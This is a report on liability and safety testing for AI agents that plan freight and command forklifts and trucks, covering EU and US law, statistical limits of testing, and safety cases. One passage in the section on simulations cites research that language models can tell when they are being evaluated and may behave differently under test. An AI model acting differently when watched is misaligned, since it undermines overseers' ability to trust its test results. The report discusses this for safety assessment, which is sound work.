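The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because of its intended purpose. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists the eight areas this covers, including critical infrastructure and employment.

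An agent that plans freight rarely fits either description. The AI Act limits the "critical infrastructure" category to safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A food warehouse isn't on that list, even if many shops depend on it. An agent that reroutes a company's own lorries uses the roads but doesn't manage the traffic on them. The act's high-risk duties would therefore probably not apply to the agent that diverted the yoghurt trailer, in which case the act would allow the company to run it without a decision log or a stop control.

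The European Commission seems unlikely to broaden the definition. It published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk class broadly. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

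EU rules on driving time require hauliers to organise work so that drivers can take their breaks and rest. If an AI agent plans a trip too long to allow this, the haulier is in breach, just as it would be if a human planner had made the mistake.

### Assigning work to people

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is intended to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. This probably covers an agent that gives the heaviest orders to the pickers who have worked fastest in the past, but probably not one that gives each task to the nearest free picker.

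The act exempts some systems in the listed areas, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. But a system that profiles people can't be exempt, and scoring each picker's speed to predict who will work fastest very likely counts as profiling.

Three articles then matter most, and the Omnibus left all of them unchanged:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. Related articles require the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) and the company using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
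- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop.
- Article 26 requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary training, authority and support. An employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system.

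None of these articles requires a person to approve every task. A shift manager who watches the assignments and can cancel them could satisfy Article 14, if there is enough time to intervene. However, a company can meet the formal requirements and still have overseers who miss errors.

### Commanding machines in a building

For machines, the main question is whether the agent is a safety component. The Omnibus redefined this as a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation or automation doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

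Suppose an agent assigns tasks to driverless forklifts to keep them busy. If every forklift reliably stops for people whatever its orders, a bad assignment causes only delay, and the agent is probably not a safety component. If the forklifts drive fast in certain aisles because the agent is meant to keep people out, a bad assignment could kill someone, so the same agent could be a safety component there. Even then, it would also have to be part of a product that needs an outside assessment. An agent that runs on a vendor's server and is sold separately from the forklifts may not be part of any machine.

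The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers the forklifts themselves and replaces a directive from 2006. It has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

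For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation requires an enclosed zone, devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk. If a machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor can only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see where it is working. The regulation defines a supervisor as a person, so an agent can't fill that role. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when it receives a remote order. Designers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, the kind Uber expected of its operator in Tempe.

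According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour must undergo an outside assessment. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a camera system that keeps learning on the warehouse floor, but whether it covers a system that the maker trained and then froze before delivery is less clear. If frozen systems aren't covered, the maker may be able to assess its own product, and the system may also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class.

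### How the two regulations now interact

Without the Omnibus, a maker of machinery with a high-risk AI component would have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where very few of the act's provisions apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

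EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational-risks body, describes the aim as reorganising the duties without eliminating them, and adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The provisions to carry over cover risk management, logging, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. They omit Article 26, which binds the company using the system, and the Machinery Regulation mainly binds manufacturers and sellers. A warehouse's duty to appoint competent overseers for its forklifts will therefore have to come from workplace-safety law.

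An agent that is high-risk because of how it manages workers stays under the AI Act. If it also controls a safety function in a machine, its maker may have to follow the AI Act for some parts of the software and machinery rules for others.

Between January 2027 and August 2028, the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements apply in full, but without the AI Act's additions. Products that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the regulation, but no such standards exist yet for AI. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

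### Standards for trucks and robots

The main international standard for automated forklifts is ISO 3691-4, revised in 2023. A driverless truck must detect people in its path and stop in time, and the parts that do this must meet a set level of reliability. Whoever prepares the site must divide it into zones according to who may enter and how much space there is. Where people may walk, the standard normally requires half a metre of clearance beside the truck's path, so that nobody is crushed against a rack.

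ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots such as the arms that stack pallets. Its first part is for robot makers and covers functions such as speed limits and emergency stops. The second part is for integrators, the companies that install the robot with its gripper, fences and controls. They must assess the risks of the complete installation, including contact between the robot and people who share its workspace.

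Both standards deal mainly with how a machine moves and how it protects people nearby. ISO 3691-4 counts control software outside the truck as part of the truck system, but its detailed requirements don't specify how that software should assign trucks. An agent's assignments can therefore make the building more dangerous even if every truck complies.

Suppose a truck's detection system fails to stop it once in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians. At 200 encounters a day, that means one failure every 500 days on average. If an agent finds a shorter route through a busy crossing, raising encounters to 2,000 a day, the average becomes one failure every 50 days, even though the trucks haven't changed. A maker testing one truck wouldn't find this. The integrator could, but only by repeating the risk assessment whenever the agent's routes change substantially.

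### Workplace duties in the United States

American law has no direct equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Act instead requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a breach of this "general duty", the government must also show that the employer could feasibly have reduced the hazard.

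The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the act, has rules on guarding machines and on cutting their power during maintenance, but no standard specifically for robots. Its forklift rule covers driver training at length, but that training has little relevance to driverless vehicles. Inspectors can use industry standards, such as the American ones for robots and driverless industrial vehicles, as evidence that a hazard is well known and that employers can reduce it.

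This approach is flexible enough to cover an agent that sends forklifts into occupied aisles, but an employer may learn exactly what the duty requires only after an accident. Some states have added more specific rules that apply when an agent assigns work to people. California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, requires employers to tell workers their quotas and forbids quotas that prevent them from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. The law still applies if an employer lets an agent set the pace.

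### Driving on public roads

The Machinery Regulation excludes ordinary road vehicles. Under EU rules from 2022, a manufacturer can get approval for fully automated vehicles, including ones that carry goods between fixed hubs, but each country decides where they may drive. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", who may work from a control room and can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. German law also requires insurance and makes the vehicle's keeper liable for injuries without proof of fault, so an injured pedestrian can claim from the keeper even if nobody identifies the software that failed.

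In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights but don't include a driving test for software. Federal trucking rules assume there is a driver, who must put warning devices on the road when the truck is stopped. A driverless truck can't do this, so in 2025 regulators gave the driverless-truck company Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

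States decide who may operate driverless trucks. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial vehicles with no driver. California had long barred self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds from its roads, but in 2025 its motor vehicle department published draft rules that would allow them. An AI agent that dispatches driverless trucks across several states therefore has to check which roads each truck may use.

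### A forklift in an occupied aisle

In a hypothetical European warehouse, aisle 9 is closed to people after 22:00, so the integrator has let the driverless forklifts go faster there, with a shorter detection range. At 22:41 the AI agent finds a mismatch in the stock records and tells a picker, through her headset, to count a shelf in aisle 9. At 22:43 the agent sends a forklift down the same aisle. The forklift detects her too late and breaks her leg.

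The picker's employer, the warehouse operator, has a duty to protect her and can't transfer it to a software vendor. EU law requires organisational measures to keep workers on foot out of the area where self-propelled equipment operates, and the employer's AI agent sent her into that area. In many European countries, however, workplace accident insurance pays her regardless of fault and largely prevents her from suing her employer. The insurer may then try to recover its costs from the other companies. Safety inspectors or prosecutors can also act against the employer.

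The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives her a claim against the companies that made the products. She has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not negligence. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on a vendor's server. It applies only to products marketed after 9 December 2026. If the operator bought the forklift in 2024 and the agent in 2027, the forklift would fall under the 1985 directive, which didn't settle whether software was a product.

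On these facts, the integrator is an obvious party to hold responsible. It shortened the detection range and relied on a closing time, when it could have fitted a gate that stops the forklifts if someone enters. If connecting the agent created a new hazard that required new protective devices, the integrator may have made a "substantial modification" to the machinery, which would give it the manufacturer's duties. The integrator could reply that the operator had promised to keep people out.

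The software maker, whose agent sent a person and a forklift into the same closed aisle two minutes apart, might argue that its manual told customers not to rely on the agent to separate people from machines. That warning may not be enough, because a court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and customers can be expected to let such an agent assign work to both people and forklifts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

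Claims against the model provider are weaker. The language model might count as a component of the agent, but the directive gives a component maker a defence if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains it. The provider would argue that the software maker chose which facts to give the model and should have added a fixed rule on occupied aisles. The provider's position would be worse if the model's input had included the aisle closure, its output had not taken the closure into account, and it had made the same mistake for other customers.

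The forklift's maker could face a claim if the detection system was slower than promised. If several companies are liable for the injury, the picker can claim the full amount from any of them, and their contracts with each other can't reduce her claim.

In the United States, workers' compensation would usually pay the injured worker and bar her from suing her employer. She could still sue the other companies for negligence or a defective product, but the states have no uniform rule on whether software counts as a product.

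### The company's own losses

The operator can't recover the cost of the damaged forklift and pallets under the Product Liability Directive, because it doesn't cover companies' losses or property used only for professional purposes. Liability for those losses, and for nearly everything that goes wrong when an agent only plans freight, depends mainly on the contract.

*Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, an article by the American law firm Foley & Lardner, warns that standard contracts protect the vendor. These contracts typically limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid and exclude indirect losses such as surplus stock and lost production. Suppose a company pays $80,000 a year for an agent that mistakes delayed data for a late shipment and books $300,000 of unnecessary air freight. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the company would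 lose at least $220,000. It might recover nothing if the court treats the freight as an indirect loss.

Foley & Lardner recommend contracts that:

- state the values, quantities and route changes above which the agent must ask a person;
- require the vendor to supply an override, and say who pays if it doesn't work;
- make one party responsible for checking the data, and say what happens if its quality drops;
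- set a realistic liability cap, and include insurance and protection against claims by outsiders;
- give the customer access to decision logs and the vendor's help with audits.

A small warehouse may have little power to obtain these terms from a large vendor, and a law firm benefits from recommending negotiation. Still, the advice on authority is easy to follow. If the contract sets a limit of $10,000 per booking and the agent books $300,000, the customer has clear evidence that the software didn't do what the vendor promised. Without that limit, the vendor can say the booking was within the agent's authority.

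The Omnibus strengthens the customer's position in one respect. If an agent is part of a high-risk system under the AI Act, the system's provider and its model and tool suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the European Union also requires the original provider to help, unless it clearly ruled out such a change. Many vendors will presumably rule it out in their standard terms.

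### What the decision record would prove

Foley & Lardner point out that a faulty decision can come from the model, the data, the configuration or a lack of oversight, so several companies may blame each other. A decision record can narrow this down. In the case of the picker, much would depend on what the agent looked up before it gave the two orders:

| What the record shows | Who has the most to explain |
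|---|---|
| The zone list wrongly showed aisle 9 as open | Whoever maintained the list |
| The agent never looked up the closure | The software maker |
| The agent read that the aisle was closed and sent her anyway | The software maker, and possibly the model provider |
| The policy check had no rule about people and forklifts in one aisle | Whoever wrote and approved the rules |
| A supervisor received an alert and did nothing | The operator, which chose the supervisor and the workload |

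The record wouldn't prove that the picker was in aisle 9 at 22:43, because it contains only the order to go there. Proving she was there would require location data from her headset, camera footage or data from the forklift's sensors. The record also couldn't show why the model chose the aisle, since a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

The picker may struggle to obtain the record. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence once she has made a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose it. But her employer, which isn't a defendant in a claim against the manufacturers, may hold the record, in which case national procedure would decide whether she gets it. The safety data kept under the Machinery Regulation is of little help, because the manufacturer keeps it only to demonstrate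 compliance to the authorities.

The record may also be gone by the time she sues. She generally has three years to sue from when she knew about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months and the Machinery Regulation for at least one year, so if she sued after two years, every company might have lawfully deleted its data. A warehouse should therefore preserve all related records as soon as an accident happens, including those that show its own mistakes.

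### What courts have not decided

Most of the cases so far concern software rather than machines that injured someone. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, an American court in 2024 let a claim proceed that a company supplying AI to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's agent, but it did not find Workday liable. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, in a case that tests whether the company's safeguards were adequate. A machine did injure someone in the Tempe crash, but Uber settled with the victim's family, so no court decided how to divide the civil liability.

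The picker's case therefore raises several questions that courts have yet to decide: whether an agent that assigns tasks to machines is a safety component, whether a frozen model is "self-evolving", and when a general-purpose language model is a component of the product built on it. The first judgments on the revised directive are probably years away.

Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap", in which technical systems can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering every agent, linking it to a responsible person or company, and checking the legal limits on its authority before it acts. This would help when an unknown haulier's agent accepts a load and disappears. It would be less help to the picker, who knows which companies were involved but has to prove which product was defective.

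Making the company that uses an agent liable for any harm, without proof of fault, would remove much of that difficulty. Blycha and colleagues call this an open question, and warn that companies may avoid agents altogether if they cannot practically manage or insure the risk. German road law shows that such liability can work for vehicles, where insurers have many years of accident records to set prices from, but they have no comparable records for agents in warehouses.

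## How could a closed loop be shown to be safe before it is widely used?

Few warehouses have used agents for long, so neither insurers nor a company that wants to release one has accident records to consult. Because serious accidents are rare, the company would have to run the agent at many sites for many years to measure how often they happen, but it would like to know this before using the agent that widely.

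A pilot at a single warehouse will probably reveal a small, frequent mistake, such as misplacing one pallet in 50, on the first day. But three months without an injury is very little evidence about the risk of injury.

### How much a clean record proves

The calculation is the rule of three, which also sets the limit on a new agent's error rate when a company decides whether to delegate. Suppose an agent fails on each decision with probability p, and the decisions are independent. The chance of n clean decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

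n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

If an agent makes n decisions without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/n at 95% confidence. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so.

A company can feasibly test for a common kind of error. To show that an agent makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 stock transfers, it needs about 3,000 transfers without a serious error. A warehouse that makes 300 a day can collect them in ten days. If one error occurs, the company needs about 4,740 transfers to support the same claim, and if two occur, it needs about 6,300. It also has to fix the length of the test in advance, because a company that stops whenever the results look good will sometimes stop when errors have been rare only by chance.

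A low injury rate is far harder to show. To show that robots injure fewer than one person in 10 million robot-hours, the company needs 30 million hours without an injury. With 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day, that takes 1,500 days, or just over four years. A pilot with ten robots would take 411 years. The target isn't very strict, since at that rate the 1,000 robots would injure someone about every 500 days.

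The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use and that someone notices every failure. Thirty million hours in warehouses where robots and people never meet would be weak evidence of safety in warehouses where they share the aisles. And if staff discover only half of the wrong transfers, 3,000 transfers with no known errors may still include several wrong ones.

### What researchers calculated for cars and aircraft

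Driverless cars raised the same question a decade ago. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, estimated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

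That figure assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock point out that measurement gets harder as the cars get better, because there are fewer failures to count.

In Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough for statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That is true of deaths but too pessimistic about less serious harm. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet could show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers after 3.9 million miles without an injury, and do the same for its crash rate after 1.6 million miles without a crash. Kalra and Paddock's report concludes that a few million miles could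 be enough for these two measures.

Testing would take even longer for aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such software runs for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

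Developers also can't avoid long tests of the final version by extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, because the last bugs are the rarest. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered this approach. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

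Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that scientific evidence can support only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, he argues, a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible, because a modest level of reliability can still be worth measuring.

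Butler and Finelli allow an exception that suits planning agents. If a system receives inputs slowly in use but runs quickly in testing, a short test can cover years of use. In their example, each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that handles one input a day needs 1.3 years. A freight-planning agent makes perhaps a few hundred decisions a day, and a company can replay stored cases through many copies of it at once.

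The time saved is limited because someone has to check whether each answer was right. If the agent takes 5 seconds per decision, 3,000 test decisions take about four hours on one computer. A planner who needs 3 minutes to check each one would take 150 hours. For a target of one error in 100,000 decisions, the checking would take 15,000 hours, or roughly nine years of one person's work. A program can check simple cases, such as whether an order exceeds the agent's spending limit, but judging whether a diversion was wise usually takes a person.

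### Updates and new sites

These calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the test, but agents change. Suppose the company with 1,000 robots installs a new model every six weeks. Each version then runs for a total of 840,000 hours. If nobody is injured in that time, the company can conclude that the version injures fewer than one person per 280,000 hours, a limit 36 times weaker than the target. If it keeps updating this often, the company could run its robots for ten years without testing any version for long enough.

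Some of the earlier evidence still applies after an update, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. The company can replay 3,000 old cases through both versions and compare the decisions. If they all match, the new version probably decides differently in fewer than one case in 1,000. That is useful for stock transfers but not for an accident that happens once in 10 million hours, because the changed decisions could include the ones that cause it.

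Safety evidence stays valid longer for parts that don't change. If the company replaces the language model but leaves the robots' safety layer alone, its earlier tests of the brakes and sensors still apply. This is a practical reason to keep the parts that prevent injuries separate from the agent and to update them rarely.

Moving an agent to a new site changes its inputs, even if the software stays the same. Suppose an agent has worked for a year in a warehouse with wide aisles and permanent staff. The next warehouse has narrow aisles, blind corners and temporary workers who arrive every November. The agent's record at the first site is evidence about the second only where the two are alike, so the company should list the differences and test the agent under those conditions.

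Driverless trucks show how quickly both problems arise. Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that the American company Aurora had four major software releases between April 2025 and early 2026, while its trucks covered just over 250,000 driverless miles. The first release drove between Dallas and Houston by day. Later ones added night driving, the route to El Paso, and a wider range of terrain and climates across the American South and Southwest. An equal split would give each release about 63,000 miles, and the later releases drove in conditions the first had never faced.

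### Simulations and digital twins

A company can simulate as many hours of operation as it can pay for. Simulating 1,000 robots at 100 times real speed would produce more than 30 million robot-hours in 15 days. A simulation can also stage events that a real warehouse can't repeat safely, such as a fire alarm during the evening rush while two robots are broken down.

But those 30 million hours measure the injury rate in the simulated warehouse, not in a real one. If nobody programmed the simulated pickers to step out from behind a rack to answer the phone, the simulation will never record an injury from that cause, however long it runs.

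A digital twin, which takes its data from a real site, can reduce the mismatch. MIT CTL's *Advancing Data-Driven Warehouse Operations* (2026) names the design of dense automated storage with digital twins as one of the MIT lab's three active projects with Mecalux. For design, a twin only has to predict roughly how much a layout can store and how fast it will run. A twin used as evidence of safety has to reproduce dangerous situations too, and a company should test that separately. In an invented comparison over one week, the results might look like this:

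| Measure | Digital twin | Real warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Pallets moved per hour | 412 | 405 |
| Average time for a transfer | 6.1 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Emergency stops because of a person | 35 | 140 |

The twin is within about 3% on both measures of speed but misses three-quarters of the emergency stops, so it would be good for planning shifts but poor for estimating injuries. A manager who looked only at the first two rows would miss this problem and trust the twin for both uses.

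The comparison has to use weeks that the developers didn't use to tune the twin, because they can adjust almost any model until it fits the past. It should also include a change, such as a new layout or a doubling of orders, because a twin that matches an ordinary week may fail to predict what happens when the agent behaves differently from today's planners.

A language model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones at rates well above chance, though less accurately than people. A simulated warehouse may be easy to recognise if every order number is round and the drivers' messages are always polite.

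### Shadow running and second models

Shadow running tests the agent on live data instead of artificial data. The agent makes its decisions, but the software doesn't carry them out, and planners run the warehouse as before. At 300 decisions a day, the company has 3,000 to examine after ten days.

This is an easy way to find crude errors, such as an order for 50,000 cases or a transfer from a warehouse that has closed. It is much less informative when the planner's and the agent's choices are both reasonable. Suppose the planner sends 12 pallets to a shop, the agent would have sent 20, and the shop sells all 12 by four in the afternoon. The shop never received the other 8, so nobody can find out whether 20 would have been right or the extra pallets would have blocked the storeroom until Thursday.

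Shadow running also hides mistakes that would grow through the loop, because the agent never starts from the results of its own earlier decisions. If the agent would have sent too little on Monday, the planner's larger delivery arrives anyway, and on Tuesday the agent starts from the stock level that the planner produced. Suppliers and hauliers don't react to the agent's decisions either.

A company could ask experienced planners to judge the cases where the agent and the planner disagreed, without telling them which choice was whose. If the two agreed on 2,700 of the 3,000 decisions, the judges would have 300 to review. They should also review a sample of the 2,700, since an agent that learned from planners' records may repeat the mistakes in them.

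Another option is challenger testing, a practice from financial services in which a second model runs on the same data as the agent. Software raises an alert when their outputs differ significantly. Arun Kumar of the consultancy Altimetrik recommends this in SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale*, with the previous version as a possible second model. The comparison can help detect gradual decline and faulty updates, because a change in one model shows up as a difference from the other.

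Challenger testing can't detect an error that both models make, and the previous version of a model is likely to share many errors with the new one. Engineers have faced this problem with ordinary programs. To protect against bugs, some had separate teams write the same program, then took a majority vote of the outputs. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli object that this works only if the versions fail independently, which nobody can safely assume.

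Testing whether two models make errors independently is no easier. If each model is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same decision once in a million. To demonstrate that rate, a company would need 3 million decisions without a joint error. It could use the same number of decisions to test one model directly and show that it was wrong less than once in a million.

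### Releasing in stages

The company can also let the agent act in only a few places at first. Kumar suggests stages in which a model must reach a set accuracy, which he doesn't specify, before it gets more authority. If the model has been weighing five variables and can now handle 15, the company should compare its outputs with actual results at 15 before going to 30.

According to FreightWaves' *McLane and Aurora launch autonomous hauls in Texas*, Aurora and the distributor McLane spent three years on their first stage, a supervised pilot that began in 2023. The trucks drove more than 280,000 miles and delivered 1,400 loads, all on time, before the companies moved to driverless trips between Dallas and Houston. By the rule of three, 1,400 on-time deliveries support a claim that fewer than one load in about 470 will be late. They don't support a similar claim about safety, because punctuality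 doesn't measure safety and an operator was there to correct the truck's mistakes.

Small stages limit how many people a bad system can hurt, but they don't justify large steps by themselves. Suppose a company releases its robots in three stages, each working 20 hours a day, and nobody is injured:

| Stage | Hours in this stage | What all clean hours so far would show |
|---|---|---|
| 10 robots for 90 days | 18,000 | Fewer than 1 injury in 6,000 hours |
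| 100 robots for 180 days | 360,000 | Fewer than 1 injury in 126,000 hours |
| 1,000 robots for a year | 7.3 million | Fewer than 1 injury in 2.6 million hours |

When the company starts the second stage, its record is consistent with one injury every 6,000 hours, which would mean 60 injuries in 360,000 hours. At the start of the third stage, the record is consistent with about 58 injuries. In practice the company would stop after the first injury or two, and it presumably has other reasons to expect far fewer. Those reasons justify the step from 10 robots to 100, because the first ten robots' clean record is too short to justify it.

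A small pilot also misses problems that appear only when many sites use the same agent. If forty depots over-order before a public holiday, they might empty a supplier's warehouse, though two would hardly affect it. To find such problems, at least one stage of the pilot should include a cluster of neighbouring depots that share a supplier and compete for the same lorries, rather than the distant sites companies often choose in order to see varied conditions.

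Managers tend to choose a pilot site where the data are clean, the staff are keen, and everyone knows that head office is watching. Sites that adopt the system later will often lack these advantages. Choosing some pilot sites at random would make the results more representative, though probably worse.

### Building a safety case

Each of these methods leaves a gap, so a company has to combine them and explain why the combination is enough. Engineers call such an explanation a safety case. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines it as a logical argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The writer divides one main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. The nuclear, aviation, rail and medical device industries have long used safety cases.

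The work starts with a hazard analysis, a search for ways in which the system could hurt someone. For a closed loop, this has to cover the whole loop, since every component can work as designed while the combination does harm. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed. Analysts take each order that the system can give and ask how it could be dangerous. For an agent that sends forklifts into an aisle, they might write:

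| How an order could be dangerous | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent gives it at the wrong time or place | It sends a forklift into an aisle where a picker is counting stock |
| The agent fails to give it | It doesn't recall the forklift when a picker enters |
| The order comes too early or too late | The forklift sets off before the picker has left |
| The order ends too soon or lasts too long | The aisle reopens to people after 5 minutes, but the forklift needs 7 |

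The analysts then look for causes at every step of the loop. The list of closed aisles may be out of date. The forecast of how long a stock count takes may be too short. An order may wait in a queue and start after the situation has changed. The picker's headset may have lost its signal, leaving the last known location ten minutes old. A test of the language model alone would miss most of these causes.

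With the hazards listed, the company can divide its claim into parts that it can test. Suppose the main claim is that 40 forklifts will injure fewer than one person in 10 million hours in a particular warehouse. For a forklift to hit someone, the two have to meet, and the forklift has to fail to stop:

injuries per hour ≤ encounters per hour × chance that the forklift fails to stop

If each forklift meets a person in its path once in 100 hours, the target is met if it fails to stop in fewer than one in 100,000 of these encounters. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 tests without a failure. A rig that moves a dummy in front of a forklift every 10 seconds could complete them in 35 days. Testing the target directly would take 30 million hours. The encounter rate can be measured in a month, because forty forklifts working 20 hours a day would have about eight encounters a day, or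 240 in a month, enough to estimate the rate to within about 13%.

The shortcut is valid only if the tests resemble the encounters the agent causes. Suppose the agent finds faster routes that bring forklifts around the ends of racks, where their sensors detect people late. The number of encounters may stay the same, but far more of them will end in a collision than the tests predicted. So the company has to record how and where encounters happen, build its tests from those records, and repeat the comparison after each update to the agent.

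A known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to find the system safe. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Having an outsider try to break the argument gives some protection. The truck developer Torc, for example, hires a third party to assess its framework, its arguments and the quality of its evidence.

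### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora's trucks are probably the most useful example in freight, because the company has published its reasoning and has since removed the driver. The software decides how to drive the trucks, but it doesn't choose which loads they carry.

The main claim in Aurora's safety case is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims below it follow five principles:

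- the truck drives proficiently in normal conditions;
- it responds safely when something breaks;
- the company measures safety and improves it;
- the truck withstands threats such as cyberattacks and misuse;
- the company itself is trustworthy.

Aurora writes a separate safety case for each use. When an operator sat in the cab, the case included claims about how the company hired and trained operators. Without an operator, those claims no longer apply, and the case must include claims about driverless operation instead.

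Each case also covers defined conditions, such as the roads, speeds, weather and time of day, which the industry calls the *operational design domain*. Aurora's software prevents the truck from driving itself outside these conditions, and the truck can pull over if the weather gets too bad. The equivalent for a warehouse agent would be a list of permitted goods, aisles, hours and order volumes, with software that returns control to a planner when any of these limits is exceeded.

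Aurora began driverless commercial trips between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Soon afterwards a person was back in the driver's seat because Paccar, which makes the trucks, was concerned about prototype parts and had asked for an observer, according to Trucking Dive. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* describes the person as a safety driver and reports that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the observer was not required. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that an Aurora spokesperson said observers could sit anywhere because they don't interact with the truck when it is driving itself.

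If Aurora is right that the observer made no difference to how the trucks drove, the miles count as driverless. The episode still shows a limit of safety cases, because Aurora was satisfied with its finished case but the truck manufacturer wanted more.

In July 2026 Aurora introduced trucks from another maker, International, with nobody behind the wheel. An employee rides in the rear seat on some trips to gather feedback and help with breakdowns. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* reports that the company completed its safety case process for the new truck and hardware before using them.

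Aurora (2026) reported on its second-quarter results call that it had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June, with no collisions attributed to its software. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, an average driver would have 0.84 crashes over that distance and a 43% chance of having none. Aurora's count also leaves out collisions that it attributes to others, and motorways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so an average driver's chance of a comparable record would be higher still.

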